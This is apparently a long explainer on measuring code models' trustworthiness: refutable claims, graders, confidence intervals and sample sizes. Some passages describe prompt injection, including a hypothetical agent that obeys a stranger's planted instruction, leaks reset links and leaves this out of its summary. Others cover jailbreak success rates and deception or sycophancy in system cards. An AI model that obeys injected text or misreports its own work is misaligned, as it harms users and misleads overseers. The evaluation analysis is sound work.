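# How to measure and report the trustworthiness of a code model

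## What a code model is and what it means to call one trustworthy

A code model is a generative model that people use to write, change, review or explain software. Nearly all code models today are large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text and source code until they can continue a given text plausibly, one fragment at a time. Programmers first used them as autocomplete in the editor. The best-known product of that period was GitHub Copilot, which more than 77,000 businesses had adopted by September 2024, according to *Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Much of the work has since shifted from completing lines to carrying out whole tasks.

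The companies that develop these models often describe them as safe, reliable or trustworthy. These descriptions may well be accurate, but an outsider can't check them until somebody states what they counted, how often it happened and under what conditions.

### One task, from request to merge

On its own, a code model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a program. A coding agent is a code model that can do these things over many steps because other software, called the harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The harness also supplies the model's prompts, tools, permissions and limits. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) advertises a model that makes plans, uses browsers and terminals, and runs autonomously. The browsers and terminals are part of the harness.

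Suppose the maintainer of an online shop wants customers to be able to reset a forgotten password by e-mail. She types a two-sentence request to a coding agent. The harness sends it to the model along with standing instructions, a description of the available tools and perhaps some of the shop's files. The model outputs a request to search the code for the login page, and the harness runs the search and returns the result. This exchange repeats for perhaps fifty rounds, in which the model reads and edits files, installs a library for sending mail and runs the project's tests. In each round, the harness can carry out the model's request, refuse it, or pause for the maintainer to decide. Finally, the model writes a summary stating that reset links work and all tests pass, and the harness packages the edits as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's shared code. A colleague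 reads the pull request, some automatic checks run, and somebody merges it into the code that the shop runs on.

The maintainer has relied on the model at more points than she may have noticed:

- Her two sentences left a good deal open, such as how long a reset link stays valid, and the model filled the gaps.
- The tests probably check that a customer can reset her own password. They may not check that a stranger can't reset it for her.
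- The mail library has to exist, has to be the one the model meant, and has to carry a licence the shop can accept.
- Among the files and web pages that the agent read, an outsider may have planted instructions meant for it. This is prompt injection.
- Every command ran with whatever access the harness had granted, including any access to customer data.
- She will most likely read the summary and skip the fifty rounds behind it, so the summary had better be true.

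Review by a colleague reduces this reliance but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues point out that even experienced developers may struggle to identify or verify vulnerabilities in code. If the reviewer is a second code model, the maintainer relies on that model too.

How much a user has to take on trust depends partly on the harness. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it also extended "auto mode" to more subscribers. In this mode, the model makes permission decisions on the user's behalf so that long tasks run with fewer interruptions. A user who switches it on loses some of the occasions when she would have checked what the model was doing. Anthropic also warned in the announcement that the new model takes instructions more literally than earlier ones did, and that users should re-tune their prompts and harnesses. A harness that worked well with one model may therefore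 work less well with its successor.

For this reason, it matters whether a claim is about a model or a system, meaning the model together with its harness and safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two could get quite different results on a test of how readily they help with an attack.

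### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that can justify this attitude. Either can exist without the other. The shop's maintainer may trust an agent because it writes fluent, confident summaries, and her colleague may refuse to use one that makes fewer mistakes than he does. Lee and See treated both as failures, because people misuse a system they trust beyond its abilities and neglect one they trust too little. On this view, raising users' trust is an improvement only if the system merits it.

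Philosophers often ask for more than this. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier separated trust from mere reliance because people whose trust fails may feel betrayed, whereas a person who relies on a clock can only be disappointed. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can trust a language model in Baier's fuller sense. We can measure trustworthiness without settling that dispute, because a test measures whether the system did what users rely on it to do.

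Evidence that users trust a code model is easy to mistake for evidence that the model is trustworthy. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic wrote that users report handing off their hardest coding work "with confidence". Their confidence is some evidence about the model, since experienced programmers notice when code fails, but it reflects only the failures that people discover. A flaw in a password reset page could go unnoticed for a year without lowering anyone's confidence. Adoption figures like Copilot's have the same weakness.

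Trustworthiness also depends on the job, so calling a model "trustworthy" without naming the job is incomplete. An agent might be trustworthy for drafting tests on an isolated machine but not for changing a live database.

### Benchmarks and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so people can compare models on equal terms. HumanEval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short Python programming problems. For each problem, the model writes a function from a description, and a program runs the function against prepared tests.

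Those tests are the grader, which is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded or failed. A single benchmark can use several kinds of grader. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 9,568 items in twelve programming languages. It runs tests when the task is to write code or translate it into another language. When the task is to summarise code or comment on a proposed change, another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rates the answer from 1 to 5. When the task is to write tests, *TREAT* checks that they compile and measures how much of the program they exercise. When the task is to spot vulnerabilities, it compares the model's answers with labels from an existing collection of expert-verified functions.

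Each of these graders can be wrong in a different way. Prepared tests miss errors their writers did not anticipate. Measuring how much of a program a test runs does not show whether the test would catch a wrong result. A judging model is biased toward some answers, and GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the 26 models evaluated. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it.

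### What the published lists contain

Several groups have tried to list the components of trustworthiness. The broadest list in common use comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers AI systems of every kind. NIST gives seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It treats the first as the base for the others. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict, and it sets no thresholds, so each organisation has to decide how reliable a system needs to be.

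Two benchmarks turned lists of this sort into tests. *DecodingTrust* (Boxin Wang, Weixin Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) named eight dimensions but tested only the first six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, and both tested models that answer people in prose.

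Wang and colleagues list six dimensions of trustworthiness for code models: robustness, security, timeliness, copyright, privacy and fairness. Timeliness means avoiding outdated libraries and functions. Their paper proposes an auditing system and contains no measurements. Its distinctive idea is to pair each dimension with a quality of the training data. For instance, an auditor who finds a model writing vulnerable code would look for vulnerable code in its training data. They also cite an earlier list for code models by Yang and colleagues, which shares robustness, security and privacy and adds explainability, efficiency and usability.

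The T in TREAT, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, stands for trustworthiness, but most of the benchmark measures competence. It has seven coding tasks, ranging from writing code to detecting vulnerabilities, and three tasks on visual interfaces. It also has a robustness test, in which the researchers renamed variables, inserted useless code or planted misleading comments, then asked the models what the program would output. The models did worse on the altered programs.

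The table sets the lists side by side. A dash means that the list has no heading for the matter.

| What a user might rely on | NIST | DecodingTrust | TrustLLM | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | Valid and reliable | – | Truthfulness of statements | – | Ten coding and interface tasks |
| Steadiness when inputs change | Under reliability and resilience | Three kinds of robustness | Robustness | Robustness | Reading altered programs |
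| Security | The system withstands attack | – | Under safety: resisting misuse | No vulnerabilities in generated code | Finding vulnerabilities in existing code |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Openness to scrutiny | Accountable, transparent, explainable | – | Named but not tested | – | – |
| Lawful and current code | – | – | – | Copyright, timeliness | – |
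| A true account of its own work | – | – | – | – | – |
| Restraint in using tools and access | Only under "safe", in general terms | – | – | – | – |

Robustness is the only property that appears in every column, and privacy and fairness appear in almost as many. Some of this agreement is only verbal. NIST uses "security" to mean that a system withstands attack, Wang and colleagues use it to mean that code has no vulnerabilities, and Gao and colleagues test whether a model can find vulnerabilities in code that other people wrote. A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the rest. Robustness is ambiguous too, since the altered programs in TREAT test how consistently a model reads code, which differs from how consistently it writes code.

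The omissions matter more to the shop's maintainer. She needs working code first, but the six dimensions of Wang and colleagues do not include it, perhaps because they regard it as capability rather than trustworthiness. TREAT covers whether the code works but leaves out privacy and licences. The last two rows are almost empty. No list has a heading for whether a model reports truthfully on what it has just done, since truthfulness in TrustLLM mostly concerns facts about the world, and none deals specifically with what an agent does with the access it has. These gaps are serious for someone who hands over a task and reads the summary, though they are easy to understand in lists written for chatbots and code completion.

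### Model cards, system cards and a verdict in words

Developers publish most of what outsiders know about a model's trustworthiness in a document called a system card. The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed that every released model come with a short document giving its intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and its performance broken down by condition and by group of people. The paper's examples were a classifier of toxic comments and a detector of smiles in photographs. Meta used the term "system card" in 2022 for an account of how Instagram ranks its feed, reasoning that several models and much ordinary software produce the result together. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and other developers took up the name.

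The terms "model card" and "system card" are still used loosely. Anthropic (2026) referred to the "Opus 4.5 model card" in a correction to its card for Claude Opus 4.6, although the abstract of the Opus 4.5 document begins "This system card". These documents also now cover more than the original proposal did. The Opus 4.5 card covers capabilities, safeguards, honesty, the safety of agents, alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend), the model's own welfare, and the evaluations that the company's policy on catastrophic risk requires.

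Claude Opus 4.7, since overtaken by newer releases, has a 232-page system card, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. In the card's alignment section, Anthropic describes the model as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior", a verdict it repeated in the launch announcement. The sentence is candid for a product launch and summarises a great deal of testing, but a reader learns rather little from it alone.

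First, a maintainer may misunderstand what the verdict covers. The behaviours that Anthropic mentions alongside it are deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with misuse. If she takes "trustworthy" to mean that a password reset page is secure, she is assuming something the assessment did not claim.

The sentence also doesn't give a rate. "Largely" could mean one failure in ten tasks or one in ten thousand. A team that gives an agent twenty tasks a day would see two failures a day at the first rate and one about every 500 days at the second. The sentence also doesn't specify which harness the testers used or which safeguards were active, and this can matter a good deal. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the system under test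 differed from the one customers use.

These descriptions are also hard to compare. Anthropic had called Opus 4.5 "broadly well-aligned", and nobody can tell from the words alone whether "largely" is better or worse than "broadly". Descriptions of risk have the same problem. In the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". In the September card for Opus 5.5, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A reader of the two summaries cannot tell whether that is a worse grade or an answer to a different question.

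It is hard to think of a result that would have contradicted the Opus 4.7 verdict. If the testers had seen twice as many deceptive answers, "largely" might still have been a fair word, and "not fully ideal" would have accounted for the additional ones.

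## Turning "trustworthy" into claims that a test can refute

A developer can make a verdict like the one on Opus 4.7 refutable by deciding before the test what to count and how many failures would be too many.

In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) propose that anyone measuring an AI system should specify an amount, a concept, the instances examined and the population they come from. If the claim is that a model writes secure code, the amount could be a percentage, the concept an exploitable flaw, the instances single code changes, and the population all the changes that a product's users request in a month. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) say that researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument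 that produces numbers, without first defining the concept precisely.

A claim about a code model needs a few more parts, because the harness affects the result and graders make mistakes.

### "The model writes secure code", in full

Here is what a developer might publish instead of that sentence. The numbers are invented.

> We tested version 4.1 of the model in version 2.3 of our coding agent, with default permissions and all production safeguards on. We drew 1,000 tasks at random from the web-application changes that customers requested in August 2026, and the model made one attempt at each. We counted a change as a failure if it passed the project's tests but contained a flaw that two security engineers demonstrated an outsider could exploit. The model failed on 30 tasks, or 3.0% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 4.3%). The previous version failed on 52 of the same tasks. Before testing,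 we committed to withdrawing the claim if the upper end of the interval exceeded 5%.

A critic may think 5% is far too lenient, but she can also repeat the test. If she finds 80 failures, the developer has to withdraw the claim. The table changes one part of the claim at a time.

| Part | Change | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer updates the model in October | The result describes a model that customers no longer use |
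| Harness and safeguards | The agent now runs a security scanner and returns flagged code to the model | The rate describes the model and the scanner together |
| Population of tasks | Engineers pick 1,000 tasks that models often get wrong | The rate no longer describes an ordinary month |
| Failure event | Any warning from a code scanner counts | The rate probably rises, since many warnings concern flaws that nobody could exploit |
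| Grader | A second model reads the code and decides | 3.0% could become 7.3% with no change in the code |
| Attempts | Ten per task, with a failure if any one is flawed | The rate lands somewhere between 3% and 26% |
| Sample and interval | 3 failures in 100 tasks | The rate is still 3.0%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 8.5%, so the claim fails |
| Comparison | Human programmers do the same tasks | The result bears on whether to use the agent at all, rather than on whether to update it |
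| Threshold | 2% instead of 5% | The same data refute the claim |

The row on attempts gives a range because real models fall somewhere between two extremes. If every task carries the same 3% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in ten attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the model always fails on the same 30 tasks and never on the others, the chance over ten attempts is still 3%.

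Published comparisons sometimes allow one method more attempts than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. The study reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one, but it allowed the new method 392 responses per harmful request and the older method only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

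The grader's errors also change the reported failure rate, which equals the share of real failures the grader catches times the true rate, plus the share of good work it wrongly flags times one minus the true rate. If a grading model catches 80% of real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, a true rate of 3% will be reported as 0.80 × 3% + 0.05 × 97%, or about 7.3%, and two-thirds of those "failures" will be false alarms. Grader errors can also change how models rank. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

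A claim that gives a rate should also state its denominator. The developer above divided 30 failures by all 1,000 tasks, so a model that never produced working code would have scored 0%, the best possible score. If only 600 of the changes passed the project's tests, 5% of the working changes were exploitable, which is the figure a team needs if it merges only working changes.

*The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* proposes a sensible limit for such a list, a "deletion test" under which a detail belongs in the claim if a reasonable reader might reach a different conclusion without it. By that standard, most published results are incomplete. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of their records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The name of a benchmark can also mislead.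 They trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" to one section of one version of that benchmark.

### Ordinary tasks, hard tasks and attacks

A developer could report three different percentages as "insecure code": the failure rate on ordinary tasks, the rate on tasks testers chose for their difficulty, and the rate when somebody is trying to cause a failure. People often quote the wrong one of these rates for their purpose.

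A team can use the ordinary rate to estimate roughly how many problems to expect in a month's work. The rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so a team that mostly builds login pages can't use the rate from a team that mostly edits documentation. Even within one mix, a claim might cover only the tasks tested or all the tasks like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because a different sample of tasks would have given a somewhat different result.

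Testers use hard tasks because two strong models may both fail too rarely on ordinary work to tell them apart. But a failure rate on hard tasks isn't enough to calculate the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails on 30% of a hard set, and similar tasks make up 5% of a team's work. Those tasks add 1.5 percentage points to the team's overall failure rate. The other 95% adds an unknown amount, and most developers don't publish the share of hard tasks either.

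A rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill, budget and knowledge of the defences as well as on the model, because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, in which 31% had worked on Llama 2 7B Chat at the first try. They sent each request fifty times with the model's randomness turned up, using no other technique, and 83% worked at least once.

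Using the failure rate under attack to estimate the rate in ordinary use, or the reverse, leads to errors. Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) warn that a team which estimates ordinary failures from attack data will probably overestimate them vastly. The opposite mistake seems more dangerous for buyers who look only at everyday performance. An agent may handle a year of ordinary web pages without incident because hardly any of them contained planted instructions, and then obey the first one that does. A low failure rate under attack is reassuring only if the attackers adapted to the defence. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection which found that testing with attacks not tailored to the defence can produce false confidence.

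### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A claim can include every necessary part and still be about the wrong quality. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality it is meant to represent. For example, a spelling test has high construct validity for spelling ability but very low construct validity for intelligence.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tests whether code that passes a benchmark would also be accepted by a project's maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. A score of 60% therefore means that the model's fixes passed the tests for 60% of the problems, which is a weaker claim than "resolves 60% of real problems". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems,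 asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by AI agents and 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR scaled all the results to that baseline.

Even on this scale, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers rejected some fixes over style, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to review, as a human programmer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

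Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so those tests may reject a different but correct solution. METR checked 27 problems for this error and found it in one.

The benchmark is a good measure of whether a fix passes the project's tests, but a weaker measure of whether the project would want the fix. Construct validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test, and a developer can often improve it by claiming less.

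*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Automation can make the problem worse by drawing evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). For the secure-code claim, engineers would attack some of the changes that the scanner passed.

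### One score or several

After measuring rates for working code, security, honesty and so on, a developer could combine them into one trust score or publish them separately as a profile.

Critics often underrate the case for a single score. A team choosing between two agents will have to combine the rates somehow, even if the developer doesn't. A published formula at least lets people see the weights and dispute them. It also makes it harder for a developer to advertise whichever rate looks best at the time. A summary can still show its parts. NIST (2025), for example, has experimented with "measurement trees", which combine different kinds of results into a summary that readers can explore and customise.

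The main trouble is the weights. Suppose two models have these invented success rates:

| | Working code | Secure code | Accurate summaries | Score with weights 50/25/25 | Score with weights 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 80% | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Model B | 75% | 90% | 85% | 81.3 | 82.5 |

Model A wins with the first set of weights and Model B with the second. Both sets are reasonable, and neither model changed. A developer that chose its weights after seeing the results could probably come first quite often.

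Averaging also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which users may not want at all. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) criticizes single risk scores for this reason. For example, good summaries do little to make up for a leak of customer data from a maintainer's shop.

Labels in words have the same defect. Samadi describes how OpenAI assessed the persuasiveness of GPT-4o against thresholds set in advance. OpenAI rated the model's voice low risk and found that its text "marginally" crossed into medium. The scorecard then gave persuasion a single label, "Medium".

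On balance, developers should publish the profile, with a separate threshold for each rate. Users can then apply their own weights, or none. If one model is better on every rate, it will rank first under any sensible weights, so the score is harmless but unnecessary.

### Objections to using numbers at all

Some people doubt that trustworthiness should be given a number, partly because a figure like "3.0%" looks precise and readers may forget that it depends on a debatable definition and a fallible grader. A confidence interval only partly addresses this, since it covers sampling error but not the possibility that the test measured the wrong thing. However, calling a model "largely trustworthy" involves the same uncertainty and hides it from readers. It is better to keep the number, publish the grader's error rates beside it, and round it when those rates are large.

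A measure may also stop being informative once developers aim at it. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without cheating, because when everyone works to improve on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it. Secret test data helps, but outsiders can't inspect it for mistakes. NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, though according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* it will begin with models that process images as well as text. The risk that developers will aim at a measure is little reason to prefer adjectives such as "trustworthy", which they can misuse without running a test.

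The objection about rare disasters is the hardest to answer. Suppose an agent wipes a customer database once in 100,000 tasks. In a test of 1,000 tasks, it would most likely wipe none, and the developer would report zero failures. That result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a team that runs twenty tasks a day would lose a database about every 17 days.

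Testers can learn more by counting more common events that come before a disaster, such as attempts to use access that the user had not granted. This works only if those events predict the disaster, which is hard to establish when the disaster has rarely happened. The objection therefore still largely holds for the most severe failures, and a developer should say which of them its sample was too small to detect.

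### What a single case can show

Case reports and open-ended red-teaming fill part of this gap. In open-ended red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail in any way they can think of. Chouldechova and colleagues strongly criticize careless comparisons of attack rates, but they accept red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". One confirmed case refutes the claim that an agent never does something.

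A case also preserves the order of events. For example, the shop's agent might read a stranger's bug report, follow an instruction hidden in it, write customers' reset links to a public log, and then tell the maintainer that all tests pass. In a table of rates, this is one more failure under "security". The full account shows three problems that need different fixes: the agent obeyed a stranger, the harness allowed the write, and the agent left the write out of its summary.

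Open-ended testing can turn up failures that nobody had thought to define, and a failure must be defined before anyone can count it. In a hypothetical example from the 2024 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, red-teamers discover that a search assistant can produce stereotypes, and the product team then measures how often it does so in typical use. A collection of failures can't provide that rate, because a hundred alarming transcripts could come from a hundred attempts or from a million.

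## Deciding how many tests to run and how to state the uncertainty

Testers need a sample of known size to estimate a rate, and that size limits what they can claim. They can work out most of these limits before running any tests, which is the best time to find out that the planned sample is too small.

### The interval around one rate

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 500 tasks. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different success rate. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies between samples.

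To derive it, score each task 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and call the true success rate p. A score is 1 − p away from the average with probability p, and p away from it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent tasks add up, so the average over n tasks has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

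> standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

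This method uses the normal approximation, which assumes that results from repeated samples would roughly follow a bell curve. It works badly when failures are few. For 3 failures in 100 tasks, it gives an interval from −0.3% to 6.3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures in 100 tasks, it gives an interval of zero width, although 100 tasks without a failure don't prove that the model never fails.

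The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error at the candidate rate instead of the observed one. With p as the observed rate and z = 1.96, it is:

> centre = ( p + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
>
> half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

For 3 failures in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. For none in 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%.

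### The dispute over the normal approximation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple normal formula for any test with a large number of questions, and asks developers to print the standard error beside every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many tests of specialised skills have only tens or hundreds of tasks. They compared methods on simulated small benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 tasks, the normal formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals that start by treating every rate as equally likely and update on the results.

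The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal method for thousands of tasks and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The two methods also give close results at 500 tasks, where a score of 80% has a normal interval of 76.5% to 83.5% and a Wilson interval of 76.3% to 83.3%.

For failure rates, however, whether the normal interval is safe depends more on the number of failures than on the number of tasks, and a good model produces few failures even in a large test. With 3 failures in 1,000 tasks, the normal interval extends below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 0.9%. Developers should use the Wilson interval for every simple failure rate, since it takes no extra effort.

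NIST's 2026 statistical guidance says the usual interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. This measure covers only the tasks tested, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next. For generalized accuracy, the usual interval is valid, but in tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST could often narrow it with a mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates each task's difficulty. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions, so a developer who uses them should publish the usual interval too.

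### Comparing two models

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 500 tasks. Only A succeeds on 40, and only B succeeds on 20. On the other 440, both succeed or both fail. A therefore leads by 20 tasks, or 4 percentage points.

We can compute an interval for this lead by scoring each task +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds and 0 for a tie. The variance of these scores is 60/500 − 0.04², or about 0.118. The standard error is √(0.118/500), or 1.5 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, and A is probably better.

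An analyst who has only the two totals, each near 80%, has to treat them as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/500), or 2.5 points, and the interval runs from about −1 to 9, so the same results no longer rule out that B is better. Comparing task by task is more precise because models tend to fail the same tasks, and the effect of that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference.

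Developers should therefore publish the two counts, here 40 and 20, as well as the totals. In the invented secure-code claim, the new version failed on 30 of 1,000 tasks and the old one on 52, an improvement of 2.2 points. The interval is 1.3 to 3.1 if the new version failed only on tasks that the old one also failed, and 0.4 to 4.0 if the two versions never failed on the same task.

Readers often have only the models' total scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for this case, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the task-by-task difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, if two models score near 80% on 500 tasks, a gap smaller than about 3.5 points could easily be noise.

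### How many tasks a claim needs

To plan a comparison, testers first choose the smallest difference they want to detect. In its simplest form, Miller's sample-size formula is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the task-by-task differences / (smallest difference)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If two models disagree on 12% of tasks, as A and B did, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,050 tasks.

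Showing that failures are very rare requires a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

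| Claim | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|
| A success rate near 80%, to within 3.5 points | 500 |
| A success rate near 80%, to within 1 point | 6,150 |
| A failure rate near 3%, to within 1 point | 1,120 |
| A 1-point difference between models that disagree on 12% of tasks | 9,400 |
| A failure rate below 0.1%, after no failures | 3,000 |
| A failure rate below 0.1%, after one failure | 4,740 |

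A team that sees one failure in 3,000 trials can't run another 1,740 and stop if none fail, unless it planned this in advance. If a team can keep testing until the result looks good, its chance of making a false claim is more than 5%.

The rule of three also requires a grader that catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the developer needs 3,000/0.8, or 3,750, clean trials.

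### Tasks that share a source

These formulas hold only for independent tasks. Five tasks from the same repository share its libraries, conventions and quirks, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. The five therefore provide less information than five tasks from different repositories.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. If a benchmark has 100 repositories with 5 tasks each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 500 tasks give about as much information as 227 independent ones. The interval around 80% widens from plus or minus 3.5 points to plus or minus 5.2.

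Real correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed 129 public sets of results on SWE-bench Verified and found a median correlation of only 0.034 between results on tasks from the same repository. This would hardly matter with 5 tasks per repository, but SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from just 12 repositories, an average of about 42 each. If the repositories were equal in size, the design effect would be about 2.4, and the 500 tasks would give about as much information as 210 independent ones for a claim about similar repositories in general.

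Variants of a single task are much more alike. Qiu also tested a model on maths problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers, and the correlation within a template was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems varied about 3.5 times as much when the problems came from 10 templates as when they came from 100. Large security tests built by rewording a few scenarios may have the same problem. At that correlation, 1,000 prompts made from 10 scenarios would give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

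After a test, testers can account for tasks that share a source by using clustered standard errors, which are calculated from the correlations in the results. In Miller's examples, the clustered standard error was up to three times the ordinary one. However, the correction needs a good number of sources. Qiu tried a related method that repeatedly resamples whole repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the full benchmark score only 53% of the time for samples of 40 tasks from two repositories, and never for samples from one repository.

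Earlier results can fill this gap. Using 10 earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Qiu predicted the extra variation for a typical new submission to within 3%, provided the sample included at least two repositories. Collecting tasks from more repositories is still better.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

When a grader makes mistakes, more tasks will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Call the share of real failures that the grader catches its sensitivity, and the share of good work that it correctly passes its specificity. The calculation that turned a true rate of 3% into a reported 7.3% also works in reverse. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

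> true rate = ( observed rate + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 )

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of 1,000 code changes. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

Testers also have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, usually by having people check some of its verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. If people have checked m₁ flawed changes and m₀ sound ones, the approximate variance of the corrected rate t is:

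> [ p(1 − p)/n + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ] / ( sens + spec − 1 )²

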